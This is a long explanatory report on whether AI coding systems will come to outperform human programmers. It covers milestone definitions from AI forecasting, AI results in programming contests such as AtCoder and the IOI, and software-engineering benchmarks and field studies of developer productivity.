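# Would AI That Outperforms Human Programmers Arrive as a Matter of Course Once It Is Possible?

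## What would count as AI outperforming humans at programming?

A common argument in AI forecasting is that machines better than humans at programming are possible and will therefore arrive. Programming gets special attention because much of AI research is writing and running code. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expected that an AI able to do all the coding at a leading AI company would substantially speed up AI progress. The argument is hard to assess because its main terms are vague. "Better at programming" could mean anything from winning a contest to replacing a profession, and "possible" and "arrive" each have several very different meanings.

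### Language models and coding agents

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it source code, and with further training it can write a program from a description. Early coding tools mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. Larger models then wrote whole functions or files from a request in ordinary English. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), current tools also read through existing projects, plan changes in several steps, run commands and revise their output based on the results.

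These newer tools are coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of their adoption on the code-hosting platform GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype whose loop takes only 18 lines of code. On each pass, the program sends the model its standing instructions, the task and a record of the steps so far. The model's reply names a tool to run, such as one that opens a file, edits it or runs the project's tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). The program runs the tool, adds the output to the record and queries the model again, until a reply indicates that the work is finished. An agent adding a feature would typically search for the relevant code, edit it until it compiles, and then keep editing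 until the tests pass.

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that someone accepts or rejects. GitHub introduced an agent that works this way in May 2025, according to Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering*. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests from five agents, across over 61,000 projects, in six months. Wide use does not establish whether these agents outperform the people who use them.

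Much of the disagreement about how good these systems are comes from considering different kinds of task. Suppose a programmer needs a function that takes a list of dates and returns the earliest. The input and output are specified, and a few tests will show whether the answer is right. Most of the work of building and maintaining software is harder to specify and check. For example, a customer wants the billing system to "handle refunds better", but nobody has written down what that means. The change has to fit with several hundred thousand lines of code that other people wrote, and a mistake may not show for months.

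Lifland and Jurkovic turned this difference into a series of hurdles. The first is to change at most 10,000 lines of code in files totalling up to 20,000, with clear instructions and tests supplied. The next is to change more than 20,000 lines in codebases of over 500,000. After that, the system gets no tests and only a vague description of the desired product, and later still it has to handle several projects that depend on one another. They expected months of progress to separate each hurdle from the next, but they had little data for most of these estimates.

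### Four milestones

The weakest milestone is for an AI system to beat the best human competitors in a programming contest under comparable rules. Contest problems come with a full statement of the task and automatic scoring, and competitors start from an empty file. This milestone was reached in July 2026, when an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals.

The next milestone is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company, if it had to choose, "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact version. A present-day AI project with no human coders, whose AIs could use 5% of its computing power, should go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This compares AIs alone with humans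 alone. Humans working with AIs might still produce more than either, so a company could pass this test without dismissing anybody.

The superhuman coder is a higher bar. Lifland and Jurkovic define it as an AI that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", much faster and more cheaply. An AGI company is one trying to build artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do almost everything. In their strict version, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's specialty but not deciding which experiments are worth running, so even this milestone doesn't cover all of an AI researcher's job.

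An example shows how far apart the two definitions are as written. Suppose a company has 200 research engineers, and an AI system using 5% of the company's computing power does exactly as much coding as those engineers would without AI. That system is an automated coder. To be a superhuman coder, it would have to run as 6,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer. If the work divides evenly, those agents would match the output of 180,000 such engineers, which is at least 900 times what the system in the example produces.

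Forecasters nonetheless treat the milestones as close together. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger". This is probably because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has tended to fall quickly. Lifland and Jurkovic's median guesses for getting from human cost and speed to the 30-fold figures were six and seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, with ranges from one month to three or four years.

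The gap between the contest milestone and the automated coder is of a different sort, and there is some practical evidence about it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering) reports on two very large software projects given to AI agents, both chosen because a program could easily check the results. The agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. They also prioritized poorly, tended to stop before attempting serious improvements, and wrote low-quality code. Automatic checks let them recover from many of these mistakes. On less well-specified work, which lacks such checks, the author found poor judgment to be the main obstacle. This is one person's estimate from two undisclosed projects, but it illustrates how a system could excel at contest-like work and still not be something a company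 would keep over its engineers.

The highest threshold is the replacement of human programmers across the economy, in banks, hospitals and car makers as well as AI companies. No standard definition exists for programming alone. The nearest is "full automation of labor", a term used by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. It means the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not they are actually used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the group's survey report, includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in its closely related question about machines that can do every task. Small changes in wording greatly affect the answers. The AI Futures Project cites 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable.

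Whether AI replaces programmers also depends on how much computing power is available. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* distinguishes being able to automate remote work at any given company from having enough computing power to automate it at all companies at once. An AI could therefore be better than every human programmer while most programmers kept their jobs, because there were not enough chips to run it everywhere.

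### What "possible" and "arrive" can mean

In its loosest sense, "possible" means allowed by physics, which includes things that nobody may ever be able to make. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives the example of a waterfall whose water is in exactly the configuration that Niagara Falls had over the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is physically possible, since Niagara Falls has just produced it, but people may never be able to produce it on purpose.

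A stronger sense of "possible" is "feasible", meaning that known or foreseeable methods would produce such an AI at a price some developer can pay. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) means something close to this by "possible and financially feasible". The strongest sense is that somebody has already demonstrated such an AI.

The existence of human programmers settles part of the first question for programming, because whatever a team of engineers can do, some physical system can do. The example has to be a team because no single engineer has mastered every specialty that the superhuman coder covers, a point AI Impacts makes about human brains in general. But no human team works at 30 times the speed of its best member, so human programmers don't show that the speed and cost in the definition are achievable. Evidence for those has to come from the hardware. Carlsmith,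 following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. That makes great speed plausible, though a model may need an enormous number of cycles to do what a person does in one thought.

AI Impacts then argues from physical possibility to feasibility. It suggests that possible things are usually out of reach because nobody can turn the description of the goal into workable instructions, or because nobody can carry out the instructions precisely enough. Niagara Falls is out of reach for both reasons. AI Impacts sees neither obstacle for intelligence, and adds that existing AI systems already do many human-like tasks at some level. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since there may be other kinds of obstacles, and it does not cover price.

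From here on, "arrival" without qualification is meant in the minimal sense that a system exists and works in at least one laboratory. Release to customers is a later step. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company would develop a superhuman coder internally, and allowed a median lag of 1.2 months between a company's internal systems and its public ones. Redwood Research points out that if companies are slow to release their strongest systems, outsiders may not be able to tell whether AI has reached a milestone.

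Routine use comes later still and is hard to measure. Redwood Research considers the share of code that AI writes a poor measure, though it is a popular one. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that the company's employees committed, yet those employees estimated that it sped up their work by only 20 to 40%.

The inference from "possible" to "arrives" needs more or less support depending on what the two words mean. Going from "demonstrated" to "built in a laboratory" needs none, because a demonstration requires a working system. Going from "feasible" to "built" requires someone to decide to build the system and someone to fund it. Going from "allowed by physics" to "in routine use soon" requires much more: a method, an affordable price, a developer willing to release the system, and a great many customers willing to rely on it, all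 by some date. These pairings are easy to confuse. Someone who cites the AtCoder result and concludes that programmers will soon be out of work has gone from a demonstration of the weakest milestone to routine use of the strongest.

### The premises

For any one milestone, the inference in its useful form is this:

1. The system is feasible.
2. Someone will pay for it.
3. Nobody effectively prevents it.

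Therefore it arrives.

One precedent for this form of argument is Carlsmith's argument about the dangers of AI. Its first premise is that certain advanced systems will become possible and affordable to build by 2070, and its second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. He assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The same method is useful here because small doubts about each premise add up faster than one might expect. If three premises assessed this way are each 90% likely, the chance that all three are true is about 73%.

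AI Impacts argues more directly that if such a system is feasible it would be economically valuable, that this value would create a strong incentive to build it, and that it is therefore "likely to be created". It notes that value to the world gives developers an incentive only if they can capture some of it, which it thinks they can, by analogy with other commercial software. It also concedes that social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive, so it calls the step from value to incentive relatively uncertain. Separating whether developers would be paid from whether something would prevent them, as above, makes that uncertainty easier to see.

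The claim that someone will pay requires only one developer with enough money, at least if arrival means a working system in one laboratory. Prevention, by contrast, has to reach every developer who could build the system, and it has to last, since a five-year ban only delays arrival by five years. A long enough delay would still refute the claim that the system will arrive soon.

Published forecasts mostly rest on the assumption that nothing will prevent this AI from being developed. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large-scale catastrophe and no significant supply chain disruption. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, after finding that some of its forecasters had been assuming this and others had not thought much about it. The dates these groups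 publish are therefore mainly estimates of when such AI will be feasible, and are not evidence that nobody will prevent it.

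## Have AI systems already beaten the best human programmers in contests?

Programming contests are the easiest place to compare people with AI systems, because both can work on the same problems under the same time limit and a program marks the results. AI systems have now finished ahead of every human in several contests, most clearly at the AtCoder World Tour Finals of July 2026. AtCoder is a Japanese contest platform, and its finals bring twelve of the world's top-rated contestants to Tokyo for each of two divisions, algorithms and heuristics.

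### Algorithm problems and heuristic problems

An algorithm problem has an exact answer. Contestants write a program that should compute it for any valid input, and the organizers run the program on hidden test cases with limits on time and memory. Trying every possibility is usually simple to program but far too slow for the larger tests, so contestants spend most of their effort finding a mathematical shortcut.

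In a heuristic problem, nobody can compute the best possible answer in the time available, so contestants compete to come closest. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives an example from a 2021 AtCoder contest, in which contestants had to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route that serves them. There are roughly 10^200 combinations, so no program can check them all.

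A common technique for such problems is simulated annealing. The program starts from any valid route and makes small random changes. It keeps changes that shorten the route, and early on it also keeps some that lengthen it, because otherwise it would get stuck on a mediocre route that no single small change improves. Contestants can keep raising their scores until time runs out, for example by finding better kinds of change or by speeding up the program so it can try more changes.

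### Results up to 2025

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was an early system for solving algorithm problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaCode was trained on contest-style problems, generated a very large number of candidate programs, filtered them, and grouped those that behaved alike. Grouping helps because contests limit or penalize wrong submissions, and two programs that behave identically probably use the same idea. AlphaCode is long out of date, but newer systems still use this approach.

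The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students, who work alone on six algorithm problems over two days. They get partial credit for solving easier versions of each problem. In 2024 an OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI's system ranked sixth against 330 human participants.

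In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three students share one computer for five hours, and a solution counts only if it passes every hidden test. In September 2025, 139 teams competed in the World Finals (UBC Computer Science, *UBC Competitive Programming team places 1st in Canada in ICPC World Finals*, 2025). The winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems (ICPC, final scoreboard, 2025).

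OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The company said it had the same five hours and problem sheets as the students, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system was a group of models. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. The models could run their code but had no internet access, an OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved, according to Ticong's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (2025).

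Students are not the world's best contest programmers, however, and OpenAI narrowly lost the one 2025 contest in which it faced opponents of that standard. This was the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals, in which contestants worked on a single optimization problem for ten hours. According to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won with about 1.81 trillion points to about 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's model, a margin of around 9.5%. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the model had led for most of the ten hours, and that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division.

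### From second place to first

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, an AI coding agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. It had come 21st among more than 1,000 people in a similar contest that May. The December task, which lasted four hours, was to plan production in a game where some machines make apples and others make those machines. Sakana AI reports that ALE-Agent beat all 804 human participants at a total cost of about $1,300. The agent made 4,773 calls to two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

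Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to find it hard because he thought a good solution needed insight from experiments. After reading ALE-Agent's logs, he said he did not find that insight in them, and he still judged human thinking to be more accurate. He credited the win to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning. It was ALE-Agent's only win up to that point, and its results across all its contests gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among AtCoder's active users.

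The July 2026 finals were a much harder test, and OpenAI's system won both divisions. In the heuristic problem, which the organizers had designed to help humans, contestants steered light across a 20-by-20 grid by placing mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks. They had to produce 100 different brightness levels with at most 200 changes to the layout. The Korean journalist 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* that a human briefly took the lead on the second day, but that the AI finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score. Such ratios depend heavily on the scoring formula, so the extra time humans would need to match the AI is a more useful measure. Dębiak, who had won the year before, told Understanding AI that they would probably need at least a few more days, though he stressed that this was a guess.

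The algorithm division had five problems and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. A human contestant solved the first problem, A, before the system did. The system solved A, B and C fairly quickly but struggled with D and E, which observers considered exceptionally hard even for AtCoder. It solved D after about three hours and E after almost six, following five wrong attempts. None of the twelve humans solved E, and none solved C either, though the system had little trouble with it.

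The next major contest gave a similar result, by a smaller margin and with a different developer. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score of nearly 400 contestants at the IOI in August 2026, with 498.27 points out of 600. Ficek and colleagues ran a system they had built on one of NVIDIA's models during the contest, and it scored 535.4. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, so the score is self-reported. In five later runs, a more general version of the system averaged about 522 points, but its lowest score was 495.0, slightly below Xu's. The next ICPC World Finals, which ICPC lists for April 2027, will be a further test.

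### Why contests suit machines

Both kinds of contest problem are fully specified, so being poor at working out what a customer wants doesn't hurt an AI system. Automatic scoring helps machines even more, because they can make so many attempts. For each problem, the system that Ficek and colleagues used writes up to 200 candidate programs, picks ten that differ from one another and submits them. The model then receives the scores and some of the earlier programs, and writes a new batch. After five rounds, the system has used the 50 submissions that the IOI allows.

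In tests on the 2025 IOI problems, the larger of the team's two models averaged 304 points when it wrote one program per problem. With the full procedure, the same model averaged 344 after the first round and 502 after the fifth, well above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the only feedback is whether a program has passed, the average rose only from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 and then stopped rising. The team suggests that pass-or-fail results give the model less information than the IOI's partial scores do. Developers can also use automatic scoring to train models, which helps explain why AI improved so quickly at this kind of programming.

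Short contests favor whoever works fastest. Sakana AI estimates that in four hours a person might revise a program a dozen times at most, while an AI system can revise it about 100 times. In 2025 its agent did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones, where people have time to experiment. It sometimes failed to fix bugs, and it kept polishing parts of the program that barely affected the score. But an AI won the 2026 heuristic final, which lasted two days. If Dębiak's guess is right, a longer final might still have been closer, but the AI was so near the maximum score that the humans could have done little better than tie.

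### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has said little about how its system won in July 2026. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on the company's reasoning models, said during the broadcast that it consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of extra software for using more computing power during the contest. He said it had no internet access. OpenAI has not disclosed the exact model, how much computing power it used or how much work people did to prepare the system. It did not name its 2025 model either, as The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* points out.

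The missing computing figure matters because "the same rules" usually covers time, submissions and internet access but not computing resources. heise reports that everyone at the 2025 AtCoder final worked on identical hardware, but this can hardly have included the computers that ran OpenAI's model. At the 2026 IOI, the NVIDIA-based system used up to 760 high-end AI chips at once, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that it did not compete with the human contestants on equal resources. ALE-Agent won a regular heuristic contest for $1,300, so winning one can be cheap, but nobody outside OpenAI can say what it cost to beat the finalists in July.

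Accounts differ on whether OpenAI entered general-purpose systems or ones built for contests. OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its systems for particular competitions, while heise describes the 2025 AtCoder model as specially adapted. The IOI system was certainly specialized, since its developers trained it on solutions to contest problems and tuned it using the previous year's IOI. They caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of programming.

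The contest milestone still stands, because it concerns who wins under comparable rules. But this does limit what we can infer from the win about price, which is part of what "feasible" means.

### How the record bears on the inference

In the heuristic division, OpenAI went from second place to first in a year. In the algorithm division, it went from having no model good enough to compete to a perfect score. Minaiev said that six months before the final, his team could not have solved most of the algorithm problems. So in this case, OpenAI won almost as soon as it was able to, within about half a year.

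But contests make that step unusually easy. ALE-Agent's entry cost less than many companies spend on a laptop, and the reward is worldwide publicity. The organizers also welcomed AI entrants. AtCoder gave Sakana AI permission to compete, OpenAI sponsored the finals, and in 2026 there was a prize of 600,000 yen for any human who could beat the AI and finish first. Because a contest win costs little and nobody opposes it, it can show whether such a system is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence of whether someone would pay for an expensive system, or whether a government or a company could stop a dangerous one.

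Keeping AI out of contests would not have prevented the milestone. After ALE-Agent came 21st in May 2025, AtCoder introduced new rules on AI use in its contests, which Sakana AI helped write. Such rules protect the contest for human competitors, but they don't stop anyone from building a system that would win it. The NVIDIA-based system outscored the IOI champion even though it was never an official contestant. Its developers trained it partly on worked solutions generated by GLM-5.2, another company's model, and they plan to publish the system for others to run.

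## Do AI systems also outperform programmers at ordinary software work?

Programmers spend little of their working time on contest-style problems. They mostly change large existing programs in response to requests that leave out a lot. AI agents now complete many such tasks, but the best still fail about half the time on a set of tasks that senior engineers wrote to test judgment. It is harder to say whether they outperform programmers, because most studies compare AI models with one another rather than with people doing the same work.

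### Benchmarks built from past fixes

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for coding agents, and several later ones share its design. Its tasks come from GitHub, where users describe a problem in a project and its developers later fix it. The agent gets the description and a copy of the project from before the fix, then writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The benchmark's software runs the tests that came with the developers' fix. If the patch passes them, the task counts as solved, even if its code is very different from the developers' solution.

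SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks and the same scoring rule. Scores on it have risen quickly. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) lists Anthropic's own figures, which rose from 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. The company had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The tests could therefore have failed even a perfect programmer on roughly a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In July it withdrew support for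 SWE-Bench Pro as well. According to *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), audits like these find some tests that reject valid solutions and others that accept incomplete ones.

The people who maintain a software project may also reject a patch that passes accurate tests. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported in March 2026 that maintainers would not merge many of the pull requests that pass SWE-bench's tests. In a minor example from *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), an agent's patch passed all its tests but put closing brackets on a new line, against the project's formatting settings, and all three judges of code quality gave it zero for fitting in with the project. A formatting tool could fix that in a second, but a patch that duplicates an existing feature, or that nobody else can follow, takes much more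 work to fix.

Benchmark tasks are also much better described than real ones. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 real requests with the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real requests, 64.2% stated only the problem, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark tasks. For bug fixes, 5.4% of real requests described how the software should behave, compared with 73.5% in the benchmarks. This information improved agents' success at fixing bugs more than any other, so *RealSWE* concludes that benchmarks probably overestimate how well agents perform in practice.

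However, real users can make up for a short request by talking to the agent. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions of engineers using JetBrains programming tools, and a third of the sessions contained at least three messages from the user. SWE-Bench Pro allows only one. A single-message benchmark would therefore be unfair to agents if its requests were vague, but detailed requests leave out the work people do to explain what they want.

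### Grading the whole job

Some newer benchmarks check everything that a user asked for. Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built one from cases where agents had given their users trouble. As the news site Arab48 reported in November 2026, they searched 37,463 requests from 26,314 real coding sessions for signs of difficulty, such as a user rephrasing a request several times or undoing the agent's edits by hand. Experts selected 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 acceptance criteria, which the agents could not see. The grading system opened each modified application in a browser and inspected its code, and a separate check tested for features that looked right but did not work.

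OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten models. On average it met 69.9% of a task's criteria, but it met all of them on only 26.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 came next, with 66.1% and 18.3%. A large gap between the two figures is expected when a task has eight or nine criteria. If Astra had met each criterion independently with a probability of 69.9%, it would have completed only about 5% of the tasks. It completed many more, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. A program with eight of nine requested features may still be useful, but someone has to find out which one is missing.

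The researchers chose requests that had gone badly, so the 26.4% doesn't measure how often agents succeed in general. The agents also could not ask questions, and the AI systems that graded them may have made mistakes. Arab48's account gives scores for models only, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks a programmer would have completed under the same conditions.

The sudo L7 benchmark tests whether agents have the judgment of a staff engineer, a senior rank that some technology companies call L7. Heiner and colleagues built it at Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Engineers of at least staff level wrote the 60 tasks, which use 25 codebases, 17 of them private. The requests are short and vague, such as "Make this faster", and the right response is sometimes a warning or a question instead of code.

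Each task has a hidden list of criteria, usually about 22. An AI grader reads the record of the agent's work, inspects and runs the code, and judges each criterion. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories, which together contain about six criteria per task. More than half of these cover things other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent checked its work, pointed out a risk or reported truthfully what it had done.

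In one task, a user of a charitable giving app wanted donors to be able to split a donation between organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the model had come across the code that did it. In another task, the user wanted a typo corrected in a file that controls a company's servers. The correction is trivial, but applying it could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. A good engineer would mention this first.

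On 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, passing 52.2% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 46.1%. With only 60 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%, and the 13 lowest-ranked models each passed 18.9% or less. Heiner and colleagues conclude that agents "do not yet reliably act like staff engineers".

That conclusion is fair but limited, because the benchmark measures agents against what experts consider good work, and Heiner and colleagues do not report how often human engineers pass. Every task was designed around a point where a leading model had failed. A human engineer given five hours with an unfamiliar codebase and nobody to ask would surely miss some of the criteria too.

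The strict passing rule also makes the results sensitive to disagreements about grading. When two engineers labeled the same attempts, they agreed on 85% of the criteria, and the three AI graders tested in that study agreed with an engineer about as often. If disagreements were spread evenly, graders would disagree about at least one criterion required for passing in more than half of all attempts. So the ranking of the strongest models against the weakest is more reliable than the exact figure of 52%.

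Results from other private codebases are in the same range. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks on billing, tax calculations and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and the company that made it also published the results.

### Comparisons with human programmers

Rankings of models don't show where a human engineer would fall. One such ranking, cited in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, is the research group Epoch AI's software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. Only a few studies have compared AI with people directly, and the clearest ones used models from 2025.

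*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) reports a tournament between programs that bid for delivery jobs and planned the routes. Graduate students wrote 12 of the programs as coursework in 2020, with two to three weeks to finish them, and members of a university laboratory wrote five. Language models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the other 40. Student programs took the top five places every time, and 33 of the 40 AI-written programs lost to very simple strategies. The best model tried to improve the winning student's program, but its changes dropped the program to tenth place.

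The students clearly won, but their win is little evidence about current systems. The task resembles AtCoder's heuristic problems, and an OpenAI system has since beaten the best human contestants at those.

A better-known randomized trial, run by METR in early 2025, measured how quickly 16 experienced open-source developers completed ordinary work with and without AI. As Danassis and Goel recount, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when in fact they were 19% slower. Developers' own estimates of their speed can therefore be badly wrong, which is still a reason to doubt surveys. The slowdown itself applies only to tools that are now long out of date. The trial also compared people working with and without AI, whereas the automated coder milestone depends on how AI performs without people.

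A more recent study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), compares the patches themselves. For tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the agents had solved, it measured how much of the edited code was necessary to pass the tests. Developers' own fixes scored 0.864, those of GPT-6 Astra 0.889 and those of Claude Opus 5.5 0.900, so on this measure the agents' code was at least as lean as the developers'. But code counts as necessary only if the tests require it, so a developer who also handled a rare case that no test covers would appear to have written superfluous code. The comparison also leaves out the tasks on which the agents failed.

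Large studies of developers at work mostly compare work with and without access to AI. Hua mentions one that used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, during which experienced developers' overall output did not change. In a large field experiment at several companies, only 44% of the developers given an AI coding tool at one company had adopted it within the first 29 weeks. Low adoption makes such experiments hard to interpret because they measure the effect of offering a tool that many developers do not use.

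### What happened when developers lost a stronger model

Hua investigated whether developers get more done with a model that has higher benchmark scores. Comparing the users of different models would not show this, because the most skilled developers may be the first to try a new model, or may give it their hardest tasks. In June 2026, however, a U.S. export control directive forced developers to stop using a new model, whatever their skill or tasks. The directive cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June, three days after Anthropic released it. Most affected developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

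Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can record in a pull request which model helped write it. Using these records, Hua identified 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days and a control group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Hua used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change from the change among Fable 5 users. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of losing Fable 5 with the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks. For example, if the merge rate fell by three percentage points among Fable 5 users during the suspension and by two among other developers, the suspension would account for one point. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

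In the full calculation, Hua modelled each pull request's chance of being merged as the sum of the developer's usual merge rate, an adjustment for the calendar day that applies to everyone, and the effect of the phase on Fable 5 users. Hua measured the phase effects relative to the suspension, then averaged those for the two phases when Fable 5 was available, 9 to 12 June and 2 to 15 July.

The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval -1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect or a modest gain. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5's release. The developers had no access to Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should have been about zero, but it was -2.6 points (95% confidence interval -6.2 to +1.1). The merge rate evidently moves by a couple of points for other reasons, which makes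 a small benefit hard to detect.

Developers with access to Fable 5 did not always use it. In the first three days, 82.3% of their pull requests named Fable 5, but only 26.9% did after the suspension. Adjusting for this gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from -2.6 to +8.0.

Hua then looked at five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, involving 1,208 developers. The average change in merge rate was -0.9 points (interval -1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (interval -4.9% to +10.2%). The new models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

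The study's main weakness is that the merge rate had little room to rise. In every phase, people merged more than 90% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows that the author was satisfied, and a better model's code might have had fewer unnoticed faults without raising the merge rate. Also, Hua could use only pull requests whose descriptions name the model, which are about 1% of the merged pull requests that Claude Code helped create.

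Hua thinks the main reason for the result is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. An Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers supports this. They mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check and low-stakes, and more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. If Hua is right, a stronger model would help only once people started to trust it with harder tasks. Hua found no sign of this in the week after an upgrade, but a week is a short time to change habits.

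The study shows that a large gain on a benchmark can leave the amount of accepted work almost unchanged, at least in the short run. SWE-Bench Pro scores of around 90% do not mean that AI can do 90% of an engineer's job. Because the study compares Claude models with each other, and the developers had access to AI throughout, it is not evidence that either programmers or AI are better.

### What remains hard

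Agents have the most trouble with requirements that nobody has written down. In sudo L7's donation task, the user did not know that the app could already split donations, so never mentioned it. Tests cannot catch this kind of failure, since the new feature worked. Agents do better when someone states the requirements, even if those requirements change along the way. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed between 36 and 44 of 61 tasks, depending on the setting.

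Changes that affect many parts of an existing program are also difficult. In the Alibaba-led benchmark, GPT-6 Astra fully completed 41% of the tasks that needed local edits based on material such as images or recordings, but only 17.9% of those that needed coordinated changes across a codebase. New programs are much easier. *Zero2Repo* (2026) tests whether agents can build a whole project from scratch, and GPT-6 Astra got full marks on 15 of its 17 tasks and over 96% on the other two. An agent building a new project can choose a structure that suits it and has no earlier decisions to work around, but most professional programmers rarely start from scratch.

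The advantage disappears when agents have to keep extending their own code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 long tasks, such as building a database or a programming language interpreter and then developing it further. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 6.9%. Fable 5.1 did much better on optimization tasks, where an agent can measure its progress, than on version upgrades, solving 45.8% of the former and 1.3% of the latter.

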